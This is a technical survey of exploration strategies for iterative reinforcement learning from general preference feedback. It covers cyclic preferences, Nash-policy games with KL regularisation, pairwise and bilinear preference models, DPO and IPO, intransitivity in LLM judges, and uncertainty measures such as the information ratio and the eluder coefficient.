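# Exploration strategies for iterative reinforcement learning from general preference feedback

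## Learning from comparisons in repeated rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on judgements of its output. Usually, the model produces two responses to the same request, a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better one, and a training algorithm uses many such comparisons to make preferred responses more likely. In iterative RLHF, the developer repeats this cycle, using each updated model to produce the next batch of pairs. In each round, the developer must choose which pairs to have judged. A pair whose outcome the learner can already predict takes as much of the judge's time as one that would expose a serious error. Exploration strategies are rules for producing pairs whose outcomes give the learner new information.

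A language model takes a text *prompt* x and produces a text *response* y. It draws its words at random, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Researchers therefore describe the model as a *policy* π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Training starts from a *reference policy* π₀, typically a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) formalizes the judge as a *preference oracle*, a function that takes a prompt and two responses, a and b, and gives the probability P(a ≻ b) that the judge prefers a. The learner never sees this probability. Each query returns only one verdict, a or b, drawn at random with that probability. If the true probability is 0.6, on average four verdicts in ten favor the less preferred response, and it takes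 about a hundred verdicts on the same pair for the margin over one half to reach two standard errors. Comparisons are therefore scarce, and a learner can't spread them evenly over everything a language model might write.

### When no score fits the preferences

Most RLHF systems assume that a hidden score lies behind the verdicts. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, every response has a reward R, and the probability that a beats b depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

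P(a ≻ b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of zero between two responses gives a preference probability of 0.5, and a difference of about 1.39 gives 0.8. The developer fits the reward function R to the comparisons and then trains the policy to earn a high reward. A *general preference model* instead takes both responses as input and returns the probability that one beats the other, without scoring each separately. The only constraint is that P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to one.

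The difference matters when preferences are cyclic. Suppose the judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent these preferences, because it would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A). If it is fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it gives every response the same reward and predicts 0.5 for each pair. If it is fitted only to A–B and B–C pairs, the rewards fall by 1.39 at each step from A to B to C. The model then matches every pair in the data but predicts that A beats C with probability 0.94, when the true probability is 0.2. This error cannot be detected from the dataset, which contains no A–C comparisons.

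Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) state in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward function depends on which policy produced the training pairs, so each new round of data calls for a new reward model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best-fitting general preference model equals the true preference probability wherever there are data, so a developer can keep it and add to it from round to round. With finite data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, the fit is good only where the comparisons are dense, so the choice of pairs matters for a general preference model as well.

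When preferences form a cycle, always giving the same response works poorly. A scores only 0.2 against C, and B and C each have a rival that beats them just as badly. A policy that gives each response a third of the time does better. Against A, it scores 0.5 when it gives A, 0.2 when it gives B and 0.8 when it gives C, for an average of 0.5. It also averages 0.5 against B and against C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

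A population's preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's do. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three equally common types of people. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each is indifferent about the remaining pairs. A randomly chosen person then prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, each with probability two thirds. If the proportions of the three types shift very slightly, a policy that maximises a fitted reward can jump from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2, whereas the balanced mixture changes only a little.

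How often this happens with real language-model responses is less clear. Ye and colleagues cite psychological studies of intransitive choice and note that fitted Bradley–Terry models predict human verdicts with only about 70% accuracy. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, because noisy verdicts would lower the accuracy of any model, including one that doesn't use scores.

### Dueling bandits and the von Neumann winner

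Researchers studied learning from pairwise comparisons before it was applied to language models. In 2009 Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims proposed a method that compares the current policy with a nearby one and adjusts the policy when the nearby one wins. Researchers at the time framed the task as the *dueling bandits* problem, in which a learner picks two actions at each step, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best action. Web search was a natural application, since a search engine can blend two rankings of the same documents and compare them using the user's clicks.

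"Best" usually meant the Condorcet winner, a single action that beats every other, but the A–B–C cycle has no such action. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) replaced the Condorcet winner with the *von Neumann winner*, a probability distribution over actions that wins at least half the time against every action. In the cycle, the equal mixture of A, B and C is a von Neumann winner. A von Neumann winner always exists because the win probabilities define a zero-sum game in which both players have the same options. The value of such a game is a tie, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that secures at least that value. The argument also applies to prompts if one treats whole policies as the actions.

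Dudík and colleagues also explain why two simpler substitutes for the von Neumann winner are inadequate: the action with the highest average win rate against a random opponent, and the action that wins the most pairings. Both choices can change when someone adds exact copies of an existing action to the list, and a large class of policies may contain many duplicates. Adding copies doesn't affect the von Neumann winner. This seems to be an advantage for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

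### The regularised game

Work on language models adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over prompts and over the responses that π gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely produce. Munos and colleagues, and after them Ye and colleagues, study a game between two policies with the score

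J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π₀) + β·KL(π′‖π₀).

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′ on a random prompt, and β is the *KL weight*. The first player maximizes J and the second minimizes it, so each is rewarded for winning comparisons and penalized for moving away from π₀.

Ye and colleagues justify the penalty mainly on the grounds that the preference model is reliable only near the responses in its training data. Human labellers also make mistakes and may not represent the people who will use the language model. Without a penalty, the best policy may also be deterministic, which poorly describes how a language model generates text.

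The penalty also makes J strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026), so the game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players must use the same policy at this equilibrium, because the game is symmetric and swapping two different policies would produce a second equilibrium. This shared policy is called the *Nash policy*. When it plays against itself, it wins half the time and the two penalties cancel, so the value of the game is one half.

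The *dual gap* of a policy measures how far it falls short of that value against its worst-case rival:

dual gap of π = ½ − min over π′ of J(π, π′).

In the A–B–C cycle without a penalty, always giving A has a dual gap of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the gap for always giving A rises only slightly, to about 0.305. Always giving A incurs a penalty of 0.11, but the worst-case rival, which gives C about 95% of the time, incurs a penalty of 0.09, so the two nearly cancel. When β is close to zero, a dual gap of ε means that the policy wins with probability at least 0.5 − ε against every rival.

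Some papers report a two-sided gap, often under the confusingly similar name of duality gap. It takes one policy for each player and subtracts the first policy's worst-case score from the best score that anyone can achieve against the second:

two-sided gap = max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over π′ of J(π₁, π′).

Because J(π, π′) = 1 − J(π′, π), the first term equals one minus the worst-case score of π₂, and the whole expression is the sum of the dual gaps of π₁ and π₂. If a learner has found one policy with a dual gap of at most ε, using that policy for both players gives a two-sided gap of at most 2ε.

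*Regret* is the sum of the dual gaps of the policies the learner uses over all rounds. In reward-based work, it is the sum of the shortfalls in reward. If regret over 100 rounds is 5, the average gap is 0.05, and at least one of the 100 policies has a gap no larger than that. An algorithm is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The choice of which policies count toward the regret affects every later argument about exploration. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, count only the first player's gap, on the grounds that this is the policy people will eventually use. A second policy used to produce informative comparisons can then give terrible responses without adding to the regret. This suits a laboratory that pays annotators to read bad answers. Dudík and colleagues count both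 actions in each duel, which suits a search engine because its users see both rankings.

Papers in this area use the same letters for different quantities. From here on, β always means the KL weight. Munos and colleagues write this weight as τ. Ye and colleagues and Lee and colleagues write it as 1/η in their theory, so a large η means a weak penalty, and both use β for something unrelated. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues apparently switch conventions and call η itself the KL coefficient. Their training loss pushes the policy further from the reference as η shrinks, and their results are consistent with this switch. The model trained at η = 0.1 beat the starting model in 88% of comparisons, against 80% at η = 0.5. If η were still the inverse weight, the smaller value should have kept the policy closer to its starting point.

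### One round of training

Ye and colleagues describe iterative training as a series of T rounds, each with a batch of m comparisons. A round runs as follows.

1. **Update.** The learner computes new policies from its current estimate of the preferences. One is the *main policy*, the one it is training for use. There may also be an *exploring policy*, whose purpose is to make the comparisons informative.
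2. **Sample.** It draws m prompts and, for each, one response from each of two policies. If there is no exploring policy, both responses come from the main one.
3. **Query.** The oracle gives one verdict per pair.
4. **Refit.** The learner adds the m verdicts to its data and fits the preference model again, usually by choosing the model under which the recorded verdicts are most likely.

Ye and colleagues ran three such rounds in their experiment. In each round, they retrained the preference model on all the data collected so far and trained the policy from the starting model.

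The learner explores at the second step, by choosing which policies produce the pairs. If it already knew the preference probabilities, it would have nothing to explore. Munos and colleagues mostly study that easier case, in which a preference model is available and the difficulty is computing its Nash policy. In their theory, Ye and colleagues assume this computation can be done and study how many comparisons it takes to learn the preferences.

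Much of the earlier theory assumes that the policy is updated after every comparison. That is reasonable for a small bandit problem, but updating a large language model takes a lot of computation, so developers collect thousands of comparisons between updates. All m pairs in a round are therefore based on the same estimate, and if the first hundred comparisons settle a question, the rest may be redundant. Batching also affects how regret bounds are read. Lee and colleagues analyse a protocol with one comparison per step, so their T is the number of comparisons, whereas Ye and colleagues' T is the number of rounds, and the number of comparisons is T times m. A regret bound in one T is not directly comparable with a bound in the other.

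### Why a fixed dataset falls short

The less demanding alternative is to collect all comparisons in advance and never query the oracle again. Ye and colleagues analyse this case with a cautious algorithm, which rates each policy by the least favourable preference function that still fits the data. Caution is necessary because a policy heavily optimised against a single fitted model will favour responses that the model overrates. With high probability, the dual gap of the resulting policy is at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and the constant depends on the size of the class of preference functions the learner considers.

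The *coverage coefficient* C compares the squared error that a candidate preference function could make on contests between the Nash policy and a rival with its average squared error on the dataset. It is calculated for the worst-case rival. If C is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires ten times as many comparisons. In the A–B–C example, a dataset with only A–B and B–C pairs can make C infinite, since two preference functions may agree on every recorded pair and disagree completely about A against C. The dataset therefore needs to contain both good responses and the responses that could beat them.

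Ye and colleagues thought that C was probably enormous in practice and gave two numbers, now dated, to support this. They put the average ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) between a trained policy and its starting point above exp(25), or about 70 billion, during RLHF training, citing a chart in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). That paper relates reward to the square root of the KL divergence, so they presumably derived the ratio from a divergence of 25, which implies an average ratio of at least exp(25). They also considered using Gemma-7B-it, one of Google's open models, to generate training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two on 15,000 prompts.

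Both figures show that policies spread their probability over very different texts, but neither measures C. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), so modest differences at each token compound. Over a response of 400 tokens, a divergence of 456.4 is little more than 1.1 per token. A preference model may also generalise from one wording of an answer to an unseen one, in which case C can be far smaller than the ratio of probabilities suggests. The Gemma comparison is also an unfavourable case, because the data come from a different model. The figures therefore make it doubtful that a fixed dataset can guarantee a near-Nash policy, but they do not show that it must fail.

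New comparisons collected between updates can fill gaps in the preference data, but only if the sampling covers them. Suppose that the main policy gives response A 99% of the time and response C the remaining 1%. Two independent draws from it pair A with C on only about 2% of prompts, so the learner gets little evidence that C usually wins. If the second response comes instead from an exploring policy that gives A and C equally often, half of the pairs compare A with C. But to identify C as worth trying, the learner needs some measure of what its preference model has not yet learned.

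## Fitting a model of preferences

A learner can measure what it does not know only against some model of the judge, and it usually fits that model by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the one that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. Suppose the judge compares responses a and b, and let y be 1 if a wins and 0 if b wins. A pairwise model P̂ then has the loss

loss = −[y·log P̂(a ≻ b) + (1 − y)·log P̂(b ≻ a)],

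and training minimises the sum of this loss over all comparisons. For a Bradley–Terry model the loss becomes −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

If a reward model scores response a at 1.5 and response b at 1.0, it predicts that a wins with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. The loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47 if the judge picks a, and −log 0.38 = 0.97 if the judge picks b. A verdict for a pushes the reward gap up with a gradient of 0.38, and a verdict for b pushes it down with a gradient of 0.62. These gradients cancel on average when a wins 62% of the time, so with many verdicts on one pair, the fitted probability approaches the true one. But most pairs get a single verdict, and the loss on that pair alone would drive the prediction to 0 or 1 if the model were not also fitted to comparisons of similar responses.

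### Pairwise models built from language models

Ye and colleagues fine-tune a language model as their preference model. They put the prompt and both responses into one text, label the responses A and B, and train the model to answer with the letter of the preferred one. The probability of the answer "A" is the estimated probability that response A is preferred. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides that probability by the combined probability of "A" and "B" to exclude any probability the model gives to other words. A Bradley–Terry reward model instead reads one response at a time and uses an added output layer to score it.

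A model that reads two responses in sequence may favour one position regardless of their content. To counter this *position bias*, both groups randomly swap the order of responses in the training data, so that position no longer predicts the label. Swapping does not guarantee a symmetric model, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output as "still highly asymmetric" afterwards.

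The asymmetry violates the theory's assumption that P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ a) = 1. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a when a comes first, and 0.5 to b when b comes first. These add up to 1.2, and a game with those payoffs need not have a value of one half. The learner can restore the constraint by querying the model in both orders and averaging, which gives ½ × (0.7 + (1 − 0.5)) = 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. This doubles the computation needed for each prediction.

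Ranking alone takes a lot of computation with a pairwise model. To rank 16 responses, a reward model reads 16 texts, while a pairwise model needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if it compares each pair in both orders. Dong and colleagues generated 16 responses for each of 20,000 prompts per round, and ranked them with a Bradley–Terry model partly for this reason. They also found it easier to subtract a length penalty from a score. Ye and colleagues kept the pairwise model but sampled only four responses and ran a tournament, which needs far fewer comparisons. When preferences are cyclic, however, the likely winner of a tournament depends on the order of the contests. In a knockout between A, B and C from the earlier cycle, the response that sits out the first contest is always the favourite to win the second.

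Ye and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on the same data and scored them on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. The scores are percentages of correct choices.

| Base model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley–Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Pairwise | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
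| LLaMA3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Pairwise | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The Bradley–Terry and pairwise models differ by a large margin only on reasoning, which here means mathematics and coding. The tuning favoured the Bradley–Terry models, since Ye and colleagues used more than 2,000 GPU-hours to choose the data mixture and settings for them and reused most of those choices for the pairwise models. The pairwise models may do better because they see two solutions together and can find the step where the solutions diverge. Dong and colleagues report nearly the same gap, with 86.4 for the Bradley–Terry model and 94.7 for the pairwise model, but the two groups share several authors and much of their method, so this is hardly an independent replication.

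These results are now mainly of historical interest. The training data contained little mathematics or code, and better data may close the gap without a change of model. A Bradley–Terry model that Zhang and colleagues trained on a different set of about 80,000 comparisons, starting from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.5 on reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark's successor, uses new human-written prompts and still treats Bradley–Terry as the standard formulation. *IRPM* (2026) uses pairwise data to train a model that scores responses one at a time, mainly to avoid the computation that pairwise judging requires during reinforcement learning. Neither choice shows which type of model is more accurate at present scales, and it is unclear whether the reasoning gap persists at those scales.

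### Representing a cycle with a small matrix

The *bilinear preference model* can represent cycles without having to read every pair. It gives each response a vector φ and computes a score for a pair from the two vectors:

P(a ≻ b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)), where Θᵀ = −Θ.

A matrix with this property is *skew-symmetric*, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Swapping a and b therefore flips the sign of the score, so the two preference probabilities add up to one.

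Two dimensions are enough for the A–B–C cycle. Let the rows of Θ be (0, 1.6) and (−1.6, 0), so that the score of a against b is 1.6 × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁). Place the three responses at equal distances around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The score of A against B is 1.6 × 0.87 = 1.39, which gives a preference probability of 0.8. The scores of B against C and of C against A are also 1.39, so the model reproduces the cycle. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which all responses lie on a straight line. With vectors of the form (R, 1) and a factor of 1 instead of 1.6, the score is R(a) − R(b).

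Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can represent any consistent table of pairwise scores among k responses. In their model, a language model learns the vectors, and the matrix has a fixed form apart from scaling factors that depend on the prompt. In their regret analysis, Lee and colleagues instead take the vectors as known and learn the matrix. With 100 known features, an unrestricted skew-symmetric matrix has 4,950 independent entries to learn, whereas a linear reward has 100 weights. Lee and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the matrix has low rank.

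Zhang and colleagues tested the bilinear model on four cyclic datasets built from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses. It predicted every held-out comparison correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. A reward score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best it can do. The experiment confirms that the bilinear model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

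On RewardBench, whose data were not built to be cyclic, the bilinear model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with Gemma-2B but only from 90.6 to 91.9 with Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies for three rounds with each kind of model, in four set-ups. In the last round, the policies trained with the bilinear model won 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points more often against GPT-4-Turbo. However, their responses were 17% to 65% longer, and their length-adjusted win rates were lower in all four set-ups. The raw advantage may therefore come from a bias towards long answers.

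### How often judges are intransitive

Cycles are hard to distinguish from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where their first preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. If each person picks the better response with the same probability on every pair, a repeat rate of 68% implies a probability of 0.8. A person's verdicts on the three pairs among three responses would then form a cycle 16% of the time, even if everyone had a consistent underlying ranking. To detect real human cycles, researchers would need many verdicts on all three pairs, which this experiment was not designed to collect.

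Language-model judges are easier to test, because researchers can query them repeatedly and turn off most of the randomness in their answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two judges compare the outputs of three models on each instruction, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Position bias affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, so its intransitive verdicts are probably weak evidence about the quality of the responses. But GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were sometimes intransitive even when swapping the order changed none of them.

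Newer judges are not always better. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Rates are hard to compare across papers because papers define violations differently. For example, *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C.

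The measured rate of cycles also depends on whether one counts documents or triples. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) examined summaries of 30 documents by eight systems and found at least one cycle in 33% to 50% of documents, depending on the judge. Eight summaries make 56 triples, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. Averages can also hide individual failures. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic, whereas coin flips would produce 14 on average. Counting cyclic triples, also called circular triads, is an old test of a judge's reliability, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces to Kendall and Smith.

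Most violations of transitivity seem to involve responses of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that near ties account for 85% to 90% of them, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were most intransitive when the three models being compared were about equally good. This limits the harm from ignoring cycles. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.52, always giving A has an unregularised dual gap of only 0.02, compared with 0.3 when the probability is 0.8. Close pairs may become more common as training proceeds, because both responses come from similar, improved policies, but the cycles among them would also be weak.

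Some cycles don't affect the best policy. If one response beats every other, a policy without a KL penalty can give that response every time, even when the losing responses form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle must exist when no response beats all the others. Xu and colleagues found no cycle in the average win rates of 20 models when they queried the judge in both orders.

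*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. The researchers repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Under any single score with independent noise, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate over C should be at least as high as either of the other two. The models violated this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. Win rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 would break the rule without forming a cycle, but some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

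Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model draws on several consistent rankings and that mixing them creates the violations, much as mixing three types of people did in the example by Munos and colleagues. In many cases, a mixture predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Mixing is probably not a complete explanation, because for Gemma 3 12B the fitted mixture collapsed to one ranking on three of the four tasks, even though the statistical test had rejected a single ranking on those tasks too. Jokes and half-lives also differ considerably from the long responses that RLHF compares.

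Developers may remove cycles before fitting a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights verdicts when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model, and then fits a Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. The paper lists conflicting groups of annotators as one source of cycles, so this cleaning could remove real disagreement along with mistakes.

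### Fitting the policy directly

Many developers skip the separate preference model and train the policy on the verdicts themselves. The best-known method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the reward-based objective, average reward minus β·KL(π‖π₀). The policy that maximises this objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

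where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

R(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But it has the same value for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference. Substituting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with w for the winner and l for the loser, gives

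DPO loss = −log σ(β·log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β·log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))).

With β = 0.1, a policy implies a 0.8 probability that w is preferred to l only when its odds of w over l are about a million times those of the reference policy. If every recorded comparison of the pair favours w, the loss keeps falling as the policy's odds grow, and no positive β limits that growth.

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not assume a Bradley–Terry reward. It maximises the probability of beating a fixed policy μ, minus the same KL penalty, and its loss has a finite target:

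IPO loss = [log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) − 1/(2β)]².

For β = 0.1 the target is 5, so a unanimous judge raises the odds of w by a factor of about 148. If w wins only 80% of the time, the targets of +5 and −5 average to 3, a factor of about 20. The constant 1/(2β) follows from the objective. The best policy against μ satisfies

log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) = [P(a ≻ μ) − P(b ≻ μ)]/β.

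A squared loss fits averages. When both responses come from μ, averaging the targets over opponents produces exactly this difference.

In Ye and colleagues' *self-play* version, the current policy replaces μ. It generates both responses, the fitted preference model P̂ determines the winner, and each update treats the sampled responses as fixed. When training converges, the equation above holds with μ = π, which is the condition for the Nash policy of the fitted game. In the A–B–C cycle with a uniform reference policy, the equal mixture satisfies this condition because all the differences are zero. Ye and colleagues found that this loss usually failed to converge, and they divided each log-probability by the length of the response. The theoretical result applies to the version without that division.

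Without a separate preference model, the learner has no convenient way to estimate its uncertainty. A DPO policy implies a preference of 0.5 whenever two responses have the same log-ratio to the reference policy, whether the judge has split fifty verdicts evenly between them or has never seen either. A single preference model has the same problem, but the learner can train other preference models that fit the verdicts almost as well, for instance as a small ensemble, and check where their predictions differ. Doing this with DPO requires training another full policy for each alternative.

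Those alternatives would also all be transitive. In the earlier example with no A–C comparisons, every DPO policy that matches the recorded preferences makes the same wrong prediction about A against C, so an ensemble of these policies would not disagree about that pair. An ensemble of unrestricted preference functions could disagree, which would show that the pair is worth comparing.

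## Measuring what the comparisons leave uncertain

An ensemble contains only a few of the preference functions that fit the recorded verdicts. The theory considers all such functions within a class chosen in advance, such as those that a given neural network can represent. Ye and colleagues assume that this class is finite, with N members, and that the judge's true preference function P* is one of them. They fit a function P̂ by maximum likelihood and keep every function P that nearly agrees with it on the n recorded pairs:

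Σ (P(aᵢ ≻ bᵢ) − P̂(aᵢ ≻ bᵢ))² ≤ log(N/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this *set of consistent preference functions* contains P*. The limit on the right does not grow with n, so the average squared error must shrink as data accumulate. For a class of a million functions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 16.8, so the root-mean-square gap between P̂ and P* on the recorded pairs is at most 0.13 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.013 after 100,000.

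The functions in the set can agree closely on one pair and still disagree widely on another. In the earlier example with no A–C comparisons, 1,000 comparisons of A and B would keep every consistent function within 0.13 of the fitted probability for that pair, but their predictions for A against C could still differ completely.

For a large network, the limit is useless if every parameter setting counts as a separate function. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 89 billion. A sum of n squared differences between probabilities cannot exceed n, so the condition would exclude nothing until the dataset held about 89 billion comparisons. Ye and colleagues note that a standard argument extends their result to infinite classes by counting only functions that differ noticeably.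 This gives a smaller limit, but they don't estimate it for a real language model.

### The information ratio

To choose comparisons, the learner needs to know how wide the set is for any two policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the win rate that P predicts for π against π′, averaged over prompts and responses. Ye and colleagues define the *information ratio* as

Γ(π, π′) = sup over P of |P(π ≻ π′) − P̂(π ≻ π′)| / √(λ + past error of P),

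where the past error of P is the average of (P − P̂)² over the responses of the policy pair used in each earlier round, summed over those rounds.

The numerator measures how much P and the fitted function P̂ disagree about the new pair of policies, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about the comparisons already made. The supremum, which is the maximum for a finite class, selects the function with the largest disagreement on the new pair relative to its disagreement on the old ones. A function that contradicts the data has a large denominator and rarely determines the result, so the supremum need not be restricted to functions consistent with the data. The small positive constant λ prevents division by zero when P matches P̂ on all past comparisons.

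Suppose the fitted function gives A a 0.94 chance of beating C, while another function in the class gives 0.2 and agrees with the fit everywhere else. With no A–C comparisons and λ = 1, this function alone makes the ratio for A against C at least 0.74. If 100 earlier rounds compared A with B, a function that differs from the fit by D on that pair has a ratio of at most D/√(1 + 100D²), which is below 0.1 for every D. The learner should therefore compare A with C. Lowering λ to 0.01 would raise the 0.74 to 7.4, so ratios are comparable only when computed with the same λ.

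### The linear case

The ratio has a simple formula when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(a) = θ·φ(a), as Xiong, Dong and colleagues show in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Let z = φ(a) − φ(b) be the feature difference between two responses. A matrix summarises the past comparisons:

V = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

If two candidate weight vectors differ by u, they disagree by |u·z| about the reward gap of a new pair, and their regularised squared disagreement on past pairs is uᵀVu. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

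|u·z| / √(uᵀVu) ≤ √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

The right-hand side does not contain u, so it bounds the ratio for all candidates at once.

With two features and λ = 1, suppose the learner has made 100 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in the first feature, and one comparison between responses that differ by one unit in the second. V is then the diagonal matrix diag(101, 2). A new difference of one unit in the first feature scores √(1/101), or about 0.10, and a new difference of one unit in the second scores √(1/2), or about 0.71. If the learner makes another comparison with a one-unit difference in the second feature, V becomes diag(101, 3) and the score for that feature falls to √(1/3), or about 0.58. The score for the first feature stays at 0.10.

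The formula does not include the verdicts, so the score falls by the same amount whichever response wins, and the learner can update V as soon as it has chosen a pair. This helps reduce redundancy in large batches, because the learner can plan thousands of different comparisons before the judge answers any of them. The general information ratio lacks this property because P̂ depends on the verdicts.

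These scores measure uncertainty about reward gaps, but large gaps are hard to estimate from the judge's verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising a gap from 5 to 6 changes the win probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. Ye and colleagues therefore multiply the linear formula by 1 + e^B, where B is an upper bound on the length of θ, and also adjust λ. The factor is 3.7 for B = 1 and 149 for B = 5.

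The formula also applies to the bilinear preference model, because the model's score is linear in the entries of the matrix Θ. But the learner can then be uncertain in as many directions as Θ has independent entries (4,950 in the earlier example).

### Why large ratios run out

In the simplest case, every comparison involves the same single feature and λ = 1. The squared scores are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is 5.2 after 100 comparisons and only 9.8 after 10,000, because it grows like the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

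With k features, the learner can move to a new direction once an old one is familiar, but there are only k independent directions. A comparison with score Γ multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + Γ². If no feature difference is longer than 1, the determinant after T comparisons is at most (λ + T/k)^k. Taking logarithms shows that the squared scores, each capped at 1, sum to at most 2k·log(1 + T/(kλ)).

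Xiong and colleagues cite a related lemma that limits how often a score can exceed a given value. For two features and λ = 1, a score can exceed 0.5 at most 45 times, however long training continues. The limit is proportional to the number of features, so it is about 2,300 for 100 features and 113,000 for the 4,950 directions of the bilinear model. These limits are loose, since only three scores per axis exceed 0.5 if the comparisons cycle through the two axes in the first example. Still, they show how a more general preference model can require more exploration.

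For an arbitrary class of preference functions, Ye and colleagues define the *eluder coefficient* as

d = sup over all sequences of policy pairs of Σ min(1, Γₜ²),

where the sum runs over T rounds. This is the largest total surprise that any sequence of comparisons could produce. Capping each term at 1 prevents the earliest rounds from dominating, since with λ = 0.01 a first ratio of 10 would otherwise contribute 100. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses an uncapped version and traces the idea to a "decoupling coefficient" in earlier work by Dann and colleagues.

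The name comes from the *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) defines it as the length of the longest sequence in which every new point is a surprise at some fixed tolerance no smaller than ε. A point is a surprise if two functions in the class differ by at most that tolerance on all previous points combined but by more than that on the new one. For linear rewards, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) bounds this length by roughly the number of features times a logarithm of 1/ε. Comparisons can never reveal a constant added to all rewards, but including this unknown constant adds only one dimension.

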